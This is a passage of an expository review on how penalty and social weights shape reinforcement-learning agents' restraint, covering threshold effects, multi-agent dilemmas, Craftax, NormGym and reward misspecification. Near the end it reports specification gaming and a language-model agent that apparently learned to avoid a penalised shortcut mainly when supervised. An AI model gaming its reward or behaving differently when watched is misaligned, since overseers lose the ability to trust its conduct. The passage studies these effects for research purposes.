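The sixth battery adds 0.5 to the robot's task return, the seventh 0.4, the eighth 0.3 and the ninth 0.2. A perfectly trained robot therefore takes all nine if the deduction is below 0.2, eight if it is between 0.2 and 0.3, seven between 0.3 and 0.4, six between 0.4 and 0.5, and five above that. Raising the deduction from 0.21 to 0.29 has no effect, but raising it from 0.29 to 0.31 leaves the person one more battery. Once the deduction is above 0.5, raising it further has no effect, even at 1,000.

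Increasing the penalty weight w changes what the agent does only when a different policy becomes the highest scoring. Each policy scores T − wH, where T is its task return and H is the harm it causes, so its score plotted against w is a straight line. The agent follows the policy with the highest line until another line crosses it, then switches. The weight at the crossing is the task return the agent gives up by switching divided by the harm it prevents.

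In the simultaneous version of the factory experiment, the two workers enter together. Each must collect wood, a hammer and the only key, then make a box in the factory and leave. The second worker follows a fixed routine, and if the key is missing once it has its materials, it waits at the storage spot near the exit. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the first worker on its own reward plus w times the second worker's, where w is the social weight.

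| What the first worker does | First worker's return | Second worker's return | Modified return | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −24 − 123w | w is below 0.011 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −25 − 33w | w is between 0.011 and 1 |
| Lets the second worker go first | −33 | −25 | −33 − 25w | w is above 1 |

Returning the key becomes worthwhile when −25 − 33w exceeds −24 − 123w, or 90w > 1. The threshold is 1/90, or about 0.011, because the first worker loses 1 point and the second gains 90. Letting the second worker go first becomes worthwhile when −33 − 25w exceeds −25 − 33w, or 8w > 8. The threshold here is 1 because the switch only moves 8 points from the first worker to the second.

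Between those thresholds, changing the weight doesn't change what the worker does. A worker with w = 0.02 acts just like one with w = 0.98, a weight 49 times larger. But a tiny change that crosses a threshold can have a large effect. When w rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the first worker loses 8 points. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues calculated the thresholds by hand and trained the worker at only three weights, so the experiment confirms the three behaviours but not the exact weights at which a trained worker would switch between them.

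The first threshold is so low because the second worker loses 100 points if it can't finish its task. If the designers had set that loss at 10 and changed nothing else, the second worker would have scored −33 with or without the key. The first worker would then have had no reason to return the key on its way out at any weight. It would have left with the key until w reached 1.125, and then let the second worker go first. The same weight can therefore lead to quite different behaviour depending on how the designer scores the other party's losses.

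Similar jumps appear when the reward depends on what others can do. In another of their small worlds, an agent had to collect a package and put the mail-room key back where colleagues might find it. The reward added w times the share of five colleagues who could reach the key. At w = 1, the agent used the nearest storage spot, which two of them could reach. At w = 5, it used a spot that four could reach, and at w = 25 it walked to a distant common area that all five could enter. Giving the fifth colleague access adds w/5 to the agent's reward, which is 1 point at w = 5 and 5 points at w = 25, and only the larger amount was enough to make up for the longer walk.

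### Why the greatest total comes at a middle weight

Returning the key raises the two workers' combined return from −147 to −58, but letting the second worker go first leaves it at −58. The difference comes from the threshold weight at which the agent switches to each policy. If the agent switches at weight w and the switch gives the other party G points, the agent loses w × G points, so the combined return changes by (1 − w) × G. The switch raises the total if w is below 1, leaves it unchanged if w is exactly 1, and lowers it if w is above 1.

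The two-stage version of the factory experiment shows the fall. The second worker arrives after the first has left, and the first worker can prepare for it by bringing extra wood and a spare hammer to the factory. Leaving the extra wood carries a 12-point penalty on top of the usual penalty for each step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the first worker 700 times, varying the weight from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01.

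At low weights, the first worker switched from leaving with the key to returning it, as in the simultaneous version. At larger weights, it also carried extra materials and left the key near the door where the second worker would enter. As the weight increased, the first worker's return stayed the same or fell and the second's stayed the same or rose, as the proof implies when others' behaviour is fixed. The combined return was highest at a middle weight. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note in the published version of the paper that the later sacrifices hurt the first worker a lot but help the second only a little.

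The combined return is a sensible target only if a point represents about the same benefit to both workers. If a point represented a much larger benefit to the second worker than to the first, a weight above 1 could be appropriate.

### Compromises that no weight selects

The battery robot passes through every level of restraint as the deduction rises. Other agents skip some levels entirely. Suppose an agent has only three policies available:

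| Policy | Task return | Harm | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 10 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Moderate | 7 | 6 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Harmless | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The agent chooses the harmful policy when the weight w is below 0.5 and the harmless policy when it is above 0.5. The moderate policy scores higher than the harmful one only if w is above 0.75, and higher than the harmless one only if w is below about 0.33, so no weight makes the agent choose it. However finely a designer adjusts the weight, the agent's task return drops directly from 10 to 5 as w passes 0.5.

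Moving from the harmful policy to the moderate one loses 3 points of task return and prevents 4 units of harm, or 0.75 points per unit. Moving from the moderate policy to the harmless one loses only 2 more points and prevents 6 more units, or about 0.33 points per unit. A reward change large enough to make the agent take the first step is therefore more than large enough to make it take the second. The battery robot instead loses the least per unit of harm prevented at the start, because the first battery it gives up is the one worth least to it.

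On a graph of task return against harm, a straight line from the harmful policy to the harmless one passes through a task return of 8 at a harm of 6. The moderate policy has a task return of only 7 at that harm, so it lies below the line. *gTLO* (2022), a paper on agents with several objectives, calls linear weighting incomplete because it misses policies where the trade-off curve bends inward like this. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses from several fixed options, and no set of weights finds all the undominated ones.

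This limitation may seem less serious if the agent can act randomly. An agent that used the harmful policy in 60% of episodes and the harmless one in the rest would average a task return of 8 and a harm of 6, which is one point more task return than the moderate policy averages for the same harm. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general result that when rewards are discounted and policies can choose actions at random, the achievable average returns form a shape with no inward curves, so every point on the trade-off curve is optimal for some weight.

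There are two reasons not to rely on this. At w = 0.5, the random mixture scores 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5, the same as the harmful and harmless policies, so the reward doesn't steer the agent towards it. The mixture also does 10 units of harm in 60% of episodes, so it would usually break a limit of 6 units per episode, which the moderate policy never exceeds. Singh and colleagues, who tried weights from 0.1 to 10 in Craftax, argue that a weighted sum can't express such a limit because good episodes can compensate for bad ones.

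### When the other agents are learning too

When several agents learn together, raising the weight also changes how the others behave. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Commons Harvest, a game in which seven agents pick apples from shared patches. Apples grow back faster when more remain, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each agent kept a fixed share of its own reward and divided the rest equally among the other six. The social weight is the share given to each other agent divided by the share kept.

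Willis and colleagues started with agents that had learned to be selfish, then gradually increased the sharing. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of each stage, averaged over five runs.

| Share of own reward kept | Equivalent social weight | Average group reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.2 | 208 | 231 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 171 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 45 |
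| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 48 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 30 |

The group's reward nearly doubled as the weight rose from 0.33 to 0.4, and further sharing added nothing. The runs varied much more before the jump than after, which suggests that some had switched to restraint earlier than others. If so, the average makes the change look more gradual than it was in any one run.

The agents' average task return rose from about 42 to 77 apples at the jump because all seven agents became more restrained, which left more apples to grow back. A larger weight could never have raised an agent's task return if the other agents' behaviour had stayed fixed.

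The agents' starting point mattered too. Willis and colleagues trained agents that had played the game alone and had not yet learned to compete. These agents learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing than selfish agents needed, but they learned more slowly. The weight alone is therefore not enough to predict what a group of learning agents will do.

In simple games, researchers can calculate a threshold that doesn't depend on training. In a two-player example from *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), cooperation is the better choice, whatever the other player does, once each player keeps less than three quarters of its own reward, which corresponds to a social weight above one third. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold.

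More sharing can also make learning harder. In Clean Up, agents have to clean a polluted river before apples will grow. Average group reward rose from 3,646 at a weight of 0.33 to 4,613 at 0.5, then fell to 4,289 at 0.6. One of the five runs became unstable at high levels of sharing, so the fall may be due to training problems as much as to the changed reward. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly reduced the group's reward. Willis and colleagues found that this game wasn't really a social dilemma, because eating the mushrooms that benefited everyone was already in each agent's long-term interest.

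Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) report a larger effect in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*. A population of learning agents earned over 30% more when the agents partly pursued personal or smaller-group goals than when they all pursued the whole population's goals. Willis and colleagues suggest that results like this may occur because an agent that keeps more of its own reward can more easily learn which of its actions were useful, and has less reason to leave the work to others.

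### When the agent gives up too much

An agent can also go too far and sacrifice its own interests for a small increase in the players' combined reward. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) demonstrates this with a modified Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players get 10 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 15 and the other gets nothing. The second player can also "sacrifice", which gives it nothing and the first player 21, for a total one point higher than the 20 from mutual cooperation.

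Each player's modified reward mixes its own payoff with the sum of both payoffs:

r′ = (1 − λ) × r + λ × (r + r_other) = r + λ × r_other

The number λ is therefore the same as the social weight w. Ivanov and colleagues trained both players at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

| Social weight | First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
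| 0 to 0.3 | Defects | Defects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.9 to 1 | Cooperates | Sacrifices | 21 | 0 | 21 |

At a weight of 0.9, the second player gives up all 10 of its points to raise the total by 1, leaving it worse off than when both players were selfish. A designer who looked only at the total would consider this the best outcome in the table.

The payoffs suggest slightly different thresholds from the ones the players learned. If the first player cooperates, the second gets a modified reward of 10 + 10w for cooperating and 21w for sacrificing, so it should sacrifice only when w exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. At w = 0.9, cooperating still earns slightly more, 19 rather than 18.9. Random moves during training could explain the difference, because if the first player defects, the second gets only 13.5 for cooperating but still 18.9 for sacrificing.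 Sacrificing is therefore better on average if the first player defects more than about 2% of the time.

The players started cooperating at a weight of 0.4, which random moves don't explain. Below a weight of 0.5, the first player does at least as well by defecting, whatever the second player does. In the experiment, the agent clearly sacrifices itself at a high weight, but the exact weights at which its behavior changes seem to depend on the details of training.

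Ivanov and colleagues found something similar in Eldorado, a survival game where two agents gather food and water and can attack each other to steal supplies. They trained separate estimates of each agent's own prospects and of the group's, then combined them using the weight λ. With one learning algorithm, agents that considered only the group's total survived longer on average than selfish agents, but most of that survival time belonged to a single agent that collected all the resources. Giving more weight to each agent's own prospects fixed this, and the best results came at λ = 0.5. With a different algorithm, the fully prosocial agents shared the resources and both survived. The main change with that algorithm came when λ fell to about 0.3 and the agents began fighting. Ivanov and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, so the differences between algorithms are uncertain.

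In shared-reward groups, some agents may also stop doing their own task. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* describes groups in which one or more agents ignored their individual task and did the prosocial work for everyone. Willis and colleagues saw one agent in a recording of Clean Up clean the river full-time and pick no apples. It received part of the other agents' rewards, but its own task return was zero.

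Slightly reducing the weight on the group's total can make the outcome much fairer while lowering that total only a little. In Ivanov and colleagues' experiments with Harvest, an apple-picking game for five agents, the agents collected the most apples when they considered only the group's total, but some collected far more than others. With the weight λ at 0.9, the agents learned more slowly and collected slightly fewer apples overall, but divided them much more evenly.

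## How much task success have experiments found to be lost?

Measured losses range from almost nothing to nearly all of an agent's task success. Agents that learned to stop killing harmless animals in a survival game kept about 84% of their score. In a simulated café, penalties for collisions and for breaking local rules cut task success from 100% to about 11%, even though a planning program that knew the rules could obey them and finish every task.

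### Three sources of loss

An agent with a modified reward may do worse at its task because harmless behaviour earns less in that environment, because the agent hasn't learned the task well under the new reward, or because the prosocial weight is larger than it needs to be. Four task returns separate these causes. U is the best possible return without restrictions, and C is the best possible without violations. M is the task return of the best policy under the modified reward, and A is what the trained agent actually earns. Then:

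U − A = (U − C) + (C − M) + (M − A)

U − C is the task success lost by complying, C − M is the loss from setting the weight too high, and M − A is the loss from slow or failed learning.

Suppose the designer of the battery robot wants it to stop at five batteries and gives it a social weight of 1.5, and the person collects whatever the robot leaves. The fourth battery is worth 0.7 to the robot. Leaving it gives the person six batteries instead of five, which adds 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to the robot's reward, so the robot stops at three, for a task return of 2.7. If imperfect training lowers its average return to 2.5, the total loss is 5.4 − 2.5 = 2.9. Of that, 1.4 comes from complying with the five-battery limit, 1.3 from the oversized weight and 0.2 from imperfect learning.

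An event penalty can also be too large when harm depends on chance. Suppose a robot gains 2 points by taking a short route close to a cat, with a 1% chance of a collision. If each collision deducts 100 points, the robot loses 1 point on average and still takes the short route, but if each deducts 1,000, it loses 10 on average and goes the long way round. If the weight is too small, C − M is negative, because the agent still commits some violations and keeps the task return they bring.

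Researchers rarely know all four numbers. They usually estimate U from a trained unrestricted agent and C from trained agents that commit almost no violations. If those compliant agents have learned poorly, the resulting shortfall in task success looks like part of the loss caused by compliance.

### Four ways to train restraint in Craftax

Singh and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. Their Craftax rules are No Killing, which concerns harmless animals, Sustainability, which concerns wood, and Proportional Force, which concerns distant enemies. In No Killing, cows, bats and snails are an easy source of food, but the agent can also plant and eat crops, so a policy that never kills can still score well.

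The experiments compared four training rules. The simplest deducts a fixed penalty of 10 points per violation. The second, a weight sweep, multiplies that penalty by 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, so the deduction ranges from 1 to 100 points.

An adaptive rule, called the Lagrangian method after a standard technique for optimising under constraints, lets the algorithm choose the deduction. The designer sets a budget d for the average number of violations per episode. After each update of the policy, the algorithm adjusts the deduction λ:

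λ ← λ + η × (Ĉ − d)

Ĉ is the average number of violations in recently completed episodes, and η sets how fast λ changes. The algorithm keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. With η = 0.1, a budget of 0.5 and a recent average of 0.9, a deduction λ of 2.00 rises to 2.04. It keeps rising while the agent is over budget and falls once it is under. Singh and colleagues tried budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. When the budget was higher than the unrestricted agent's average number of violations, λ stayed near zero.

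The remaining rule sets a per-episode budget. It scores each episode as a whole, using the task return R and the number of violations v:

u = σ(12 × (k + 0.5 − v)) × R − ρ × v

Here k is the number of violations the designer tolerates, ρ is a charge for each one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a function that switches from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as x goes from negative to positive. The agent therefore keeps its task return if it stays within budget and loses almost all of it otherwise. Suppose k = 1, ρ = 1, and each kill adds 2.5 points to a task return of 32:

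| Kills in the episode | Task return | Score u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 1 | 34.5 | 33.4 |
| 2 | 37.0 | −1.9 |

The best choice is exactly one kill. A good episode can't compensate for a bad one, because the algorithm scores each episode before averaging.

A single score at the end of a long game gives the agent little guidance, so Singh and colleagues rewarded the agent with the change in u at every step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score because the intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The agent also observes its running totals, since the right action depends on whether it has already used its allowance.

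The study covers 61 configurations, each trained with three random seeds, for a total of 183 runs. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so comparing runs with different seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. Every run used the same network and learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and lasted a billion steps. Singh and colleagues then scored each configuration over roughly 2,400 episodes.

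### What it cost to stop killing

On No Killing, the unrestricted agent scored 37.05. The table compares it with five of the restrained agents.

| Training rule | Task return | Episodes with a kill | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 37.1 | 95% | 0 |
| Fixed penalty, episode continues | 31.8 | 1% | 5.2 |
| Weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 1.8 |
| Adaptive penalty, average budget 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 2.7 |
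| Per-episode budget of 0 | 30.9 | 0% | 6.2 |
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 56% | 2.9 |

Under every rule that achieved strict compliance, agents lost between 5.2 and 6.2 points, keeping about 84% of the unrestricted score. Singh and colleagues interpret this as the loss that compliance requires in the game. The similar losses across rules support this interpretation, since a badly designed reward would probably have made one rule score much lower than the others. But all the agents shared a network and a learning algorithm, PPO. If PPO was slow to discover good farming strategies, every compliant agent would have scored lower as a result, so the loss that compliance requires could be less than 5 points.

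With a weight of 0.1, the agent loses little task success, but 76% of episodes still contain a kill. This weight reduces the deduction for a kill from 10 points to 1, while Singh and colleagues put the value of a kill at about 2.5 points. The threshold argument implies that a deduction removes only the acts worth less than it, so most of the incentive to kill remains.

The deduction of 1 had some effect, which suggests that kills differ in value. Judging from the size of the test and the number of completed episodes, an episode lasts about 330 steps. At the published violation rates, the unrestricted agent made about 2.4 kills per episode and the agent with a weight of 0.1 made about 1.0. Giving up those 1.4 kills lowered the score by 1.8 points, or about 1.3 per kill. Giving up the last one lowered it by roughly 4 more. These rough figures fit Singh and colleagues' interpretation that the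 temptation is concentrated in the first kill of an episode. A designer can therefore prevent most of the harm with a fairly small loss of points, but preventing all of it takes a much larger one.

### The same average, with different worst episodes

The four rules share one trade-off curve but spread the violations differently across episodes. Singh and colleagues took three agents with similar task returns and compared the worst tenth of each agent's episodes.

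| Training rule | Task return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adaptive penalty, average budget 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent kept to its limit in 99.6% of episodes and never made three kills, while the agent with a weight of 0.1 made three or more in 1.7% of episodes. Singh and colleagues also let agents with a weighted reward observe the same running totals. Their worst episodes were about as bad as those of other weighted agents with similar returns, so the per-episode agent's advantage came from the scoring rule rather than the extra information.

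But the gap between 1.04 and 2.20 overstates the effect of the rule. The agent with a weight of 0.1 killed about twice as often on average as the other two, so some of its bad episodes reflect a different trade-off between return and killing. Another weighted agent, with a return of 32.9, averaged 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes. The fairest comparison on No Killing is between the per-episode and adaptive agents, which differ only slightly.

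The difference was much larger on Sustainability. At a task return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, compared with 3.73 for the adaptive agent. The per-episode agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, and the adaptive agent did so in 55%. But one training run collapsed in this dilemma, and the per-episode agent had little reason to use its allowance, because an extra unit of wood was worth about 1.1 points and carried a charge of 1. On average return alone, one strong fixed weight did best in that part of the curve.

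Agents also seem harder to train with per-episode budgets. Task return fell from 34.15 to 34.00 and then 33.24 as the No Killing allowance rose from one kill to two and then four, although a larger allowance should have let the agent earn more. The worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. Under the four-kill rule, the agent with a weight of 0.1 would have scored about 34.3 after the charge of 1 for each kill. The agent trained on that rule could not have scored above 33.2, so it had not found the best policy for its own reward. Discounting may be partly responsible, because the step-by-step changes in u no longer add up exactly when the algorithm discounts them. Singh and colleagues put the resulting bias at up to 3 or 4 points, as large as many of the losses they were comparing.

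The unrestricted agent rarely struck distant enemies in Proportional Force, so the results there are weak evidence of how much task success an agent loses by complying. One version of the per-episode rule, which used a score fitted to example episodes, still lost about 1.5 points without making the agent any safer, because the fitted score ranked some violations wrongly. This version's results varied by 4.5 points, so the loss is uncertain.

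All of these results come from one game, with three seeds per configuration. Two of the paper's tables appear to give different figures, 0.48 and 0.56, for how often the per-episode agent with an allowance of one kills at all. The 0.48 may be a misplaced entry, because it is also the adaptive agent's figure and the published violation rate fits 0.56 better. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison of worst episodes.

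### When an agent learns to stand still

The restrained agents in Craftax still learned to play, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a case in *NormGym* where penalties largely stopped agents from learning their task. A newcomer enters a simulated café where there are already several other agents. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and must follow a hidden rule, such as staying out of a marked zone or queueing in a zigzag. The rules are deliberately arbitrary and protect nobody, so breaking one is not in itself selfish, but the penalty works in the same way as one for a selfish act.

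The newcomer earned 10 points for each goal and lost 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation. Li and colleagues trained a separate deep Q-network for each of 50 rules, using two network designs. They then repeated the training without the penalties for collisions and violations.

| | Simple network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Task success without penalties | 100.0% | 98.3% |
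| Task success with penalties | 10.7% | 16.0% |
| Finished with no violation, trained without penalties | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Finished with no violation, trained with penalties | 8.0% | 12.7% |

A planner that knew the rules completed both goals without a violation in every test, so following the rules accounted for none of the lost task success. The trained agents spent about 55% of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else.

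The rewards help explain this. A single violation cancels the reward for both goals, and an untrained agent that wanders breaks rules constantly. An agent that stands still for a 200-step training episode loses only 20 points. By the end of training, the simple networks averaged −25.4 points per episode and the convolutional ones −20.8, no better than standing still. A newcomer that reached both goals in 50 steps without breaking a rule would have earned 15, but the agents seldom learned to do this.

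Learning failed most when the cause of the penalty was hard to identify. When the rule depended only on which square the agent entered, the two networks finished without a violation in 33% and 44% of episodes. When the rule concerned timing, direction of movement or the shape of a queue, neither network finished any episode without a violation.

Li and colleagues then tried to help the agents by adding 6 points for each step towards the goal and deducting 6 for each step away. Task success rose to 39.0% and 54.7%, but the share of episodes finished without a violation was 8.7% and 7.3%, no better overall than before. The agents had relearned how to reach their goals but had not learned the rules. The experiment can't show which penalty caused the drop in task success, because Li and colleagues removed both together. They also trained only one agent per rule for each network and reward, but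 chance is unlikely to explain a drop so large and so similar in both designs.

*MoralityGym* found that the training method can matter a great deal even when the moral rules stay the same. Its main comparison scores each agent from 0 to 1 on how well it follows a ranked list of moral rules. PPO with a fixed deduction for moral costs scored highest in all 14 comparisons. PPO with an adaptive penalty scored lower than PPO with no penalty in six of them. In Craftax, by contrast, fixed and adaptive penalties did about equally well.

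The moral scores don't measure how much task return the agents lost, and they can be misleading by themselves because an agent can avoid most harm by accomplishing very little. In one dilemma where the agent could sacrifice itself, ordinary PPO scored 0.192 and the fixed deduction raised this to 0.996, but an agent that chose its actions at random scored 0.955.

### Sparing the cat

Some of the task performance lost with Empathic DQN came from slow learning, and some came from discouraging selfish acts. In this method, a robot estimates the reward it would get in another party's place. In Bussmann and colleagues' cat experiment, the robot earned one point for each step it survived, up to 500. When the robot and a cat collided, the one that had been above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, but if a cat was harmed, it only left the room.

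Robots with a lower selfishness weight b harmed the cat less often, but they also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps. The cat was the only danger in the room, so robots that spared it had to keep avoiding it for the rest of the episode.

With enough training, the less selfish robots learned to survive without harming the cat. Much of the early gap therefore came from slow learning, since avoiding the cat takes more skill than getting rid of it. The lasting loss in task performance may be small, but Bussmann and colleagues report their results as learning curves averaged over five runs, with no final figures in the text.

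For comparison, they trained an ordinary robot with a hand-coded penalty of 100 points for each harm to the cat. This equals the reward for surviving 100 steps, a fifth of the longest possible episode. The penalty also reduced harm, and it needed no imagined swap of positions, but the designers had to know in advance to penalise harming the cat.

The battery experiment shows that giving the other party too much weight can reduce the robot's task return and also make the division of rewards less equal. Bussmann and colleagues scored each division with the equality measure from their simpler fairness design, which is 0 if either party gets nothing and 1 if both get the same amount. The robot took most of the batteries at b = 1 and collected fewer as b fell. Equality was highest at b = 0.5. Lowering b to 0.25 reduced both equality and the robot's task return, and the robot then took fewer batteries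 than the person, even though the person was moving at random. A battery that the robot left behind may also have gone to nobody, since a person who moves at random can miss it.

The hand-coded comparison, which multiplied the robot's reward by that measure, has no selfishness weight to set too high or too low. But the designer has to decide beforehand that an even split is the goal, and the code needs the person's total reward. Bussmann and colleagues again ran each version five times.

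### Rescuing people at the cost of a detour

Other researchers have built worlds in which considerate behaviour reduces task performance very little. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, based theirs on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. An agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash every vat next to it, which sometimes clears a shortcut and sometimes frees a trapped person. It earns no task reward for sparing vats or freeing the person.

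Tong and colleagues add two terms, which both come from imagined tasks. The program invents several random reward functions and learns, from the agent's ordinary experience, how much the agent could earn under each. It then compares the value of an action with the value of doing nothing. D is the average loss across the imagined tasks, counting any gain as zero. E is the average change when the program makes the same comparison from the other person's position. The modified reward is:

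r′ = (r − α × D + β × E) / ((α + β)/2)

Suppose smashing a vat changes the value of four imagined tasks by −0.2, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1. D counts only the losses, so it is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.1. If the same action raises the value of a trapped person's position by 0.5 on average, E is 0.5, and with α = β the agent gains more from smashing the vat than it loses. The program can estimate the value of being trapped because the agent can enter a vat itself and be stuck there until the episode ends.

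With the full modified reward, the agent still reached its goal in all six worlds. In a world where a trapped person was away from the direct route, it rescued the person in 99.8% of episodes, while the agent with only the task reward never did. In a world where smashing an empty vat opened a shortcut, the modified reward raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to 99%.

Agents trained with the damage penalty but without the rescue term were too cautious. In the four worlds with a trapped person, they left the person in the vat almost every time. Adding the rescue term fixed this, and the damage penalty then made little difference in those worlds. In the most complicated one, the full reward left 52% of vats intact, compared with 56% for the rescue term alone.

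Tong and colleagues don't tabulate task returns, so the loss from detours has to be worked out from the reward scale. Ten extra steps reduce the return by 0.1 points, a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal. The loss is small partly because the designers made sure the agent could make any rescue and still finish the task.

Larger weights had little further effect. Tong and colleagues tried several settings of α and β between 1 and 20, and in most worlds the results were almost the same. At 1, the penalty was too small to stop the agent from smashing empty vats for a shortcut. At 20, the formula shrinks the task reward to a twentieth of its original size, yet the agent still went to the goal after dealing with the vats, because no other behaviour earned more reward. An oversized weight reduces task success only where the prosocial terms keep diverting the agent from its task.

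Empathic DQN, run in the same six worlds, also reached the goal in all of them, but it smashed vats to take shortcuts and rescued people mainly when they were close to its path. Agents with equal task success can therefore differ greatly in how much they help. Task success can also vary among equally harmless agents.

### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

These results can't be meaningfully combined into a typical percentage loss, because a percentage depends on where an environment's designer sets the zero point of the score. The strict agents in Craftax kept about 31 of 37 points, or 84%. If the game gave every agent 100 free points, they would keep 131 of 137, or 96%, with the same behaviour. In the factory experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, returning the key lowered the first worker's return from −24 to −25. A bonus of 30 for leaving the factory would change those scores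 to 6 and 5, making the same one-point drop a loss of 17%.

The loss also depends on how much the environment rewards harm. Singh and colleagues set the wood limit at eight units because the unrestricted agent usually cut more. With a limit of 20, the agent would rarely have had to change its behaviour, so the measured loss would have been close to zero. An average across studies would mostly reflect how much researchers chose to reward harm in their environments.

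The loss found can depend on how success is measured, even within one environment. Li and colleagues designed every test in the café so that the shortest route broke the rule. Obeying the rule therefore added steps but didn't reduce task success, because the planner still finished in time. Craftax counts points without capping them at completion of a task, so a delay that uses up part of an episode can lower the score.

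Losses are also hard to measure when success rates are very low. In one comparison in *RLVP* (2026), a language-model agent succeeded at 9.7% of tasks with a harm penalty and 12.2% without one. That is a relative loss of about 20%, but the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

A change in task success can't be expressed as a percentage when the original agent scored zero. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a cleaning agent that scored well on its written reward by using an exploit, an action called COVER, but earned a true reward of 0. Another agent, trained with a penalty on the exploit, earned a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4. The penalty may not account for the whole gain, because the second agent trained for 800 episodes and the first for only 500.

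## Why do hand-designed reward changes miss what the designer meant?

An agent can avoid a penalty without becoming any less selfish. In an invented example, an agent in an orchard can pick 6 apples of its own and 10 that a neighbour needs. Each apple adds 1 point to its task return. The designer deducts c points for each of the neighbour's apples that the agent takes while the neighbour is watching. The agent can instead wait to take them until the neighbour looks away, but then it has time to pick only 2 of its own.

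| What the agent does | Task return | Recorded violations | Apples the neighbour loses | Modified return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes everything openly | 16 | 10 | 10 | 16 − 10c |
| Waits, then takes the neighbour's apples unseen | 12 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Takes only its own | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The agent does best by taking everything openly while c is below 0.4. Above 0.4 it waits, and recorded violations drop from 10 to 0, but the neighbour still loses all 10 apples. The agent also gives up 4 apples, which benefits nobody. Raising c further has no effect, because an agent that waits never incurs it.

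A designer who looked only at task return and recorded violations would think the agent had become honest and lost 4 points by it, when real honesty would lose it 10. If the designer instead deducts c for every apple the neighbour loses, seen or unseen, waiting earns 12 − 10c, and the agent takes only its own apples once c exceeds 1. The original penalty would have failed at any value of c because it counted only recorded violations.

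### Counting something other than the harm

Researchers call a written reward a proxy when it stands in for a true reward, which would capture exactly what the designer wants. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine imperfect proxies for simulations of road traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, then scored them by a true reward not used in training. They sorted the proxies' errors into three kinds.

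| Kind of error | What is wrong with the proxy | Proxies tested | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It measures the right things but weights them wrongly | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | It uses a different measure for the same idea | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | It measures the right thing over too small an area or period | 1 | 1 |

The orchard penalty has a scope error because it counts stolen apples only while the neighbour is watching. Across the nine hand-picked proxies, measuring the wrong thing seems to do more damage than choosing the wrong weight, but nine is too few for firm conclusions.

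Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested a penalty much like the one in the orchard. Their agents were language models moving around a small grid presented as text. A shortcut crossed a penalised square, but the agent lost points there only when a supervisor was present. A hidden score measured whether the agent kept to the safe route regardless of supervision. Four models that had no training on the task took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. One of them, GPT-5-mini, averaged 28.1 points on the reward it received and 13.4 on the hidden score. The models' prompts didn't mention rewards or penalties, so they weren't evading the supervisor.

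Training seems to have brought the behaviour closer to the orchard agent's. A model with 14 billion parameters, trained on the visible reward, reached about 40 points, near the estimated maximum, while its hidden score rose only to about 25. It would be unlikely to score so high if it were still incurring the penalty under supervision, so it had probably learned to avoid the shortcut mainly when watched. The result is provisional because the run ended before training had converged. The rule in this grid also does not protect anyone.

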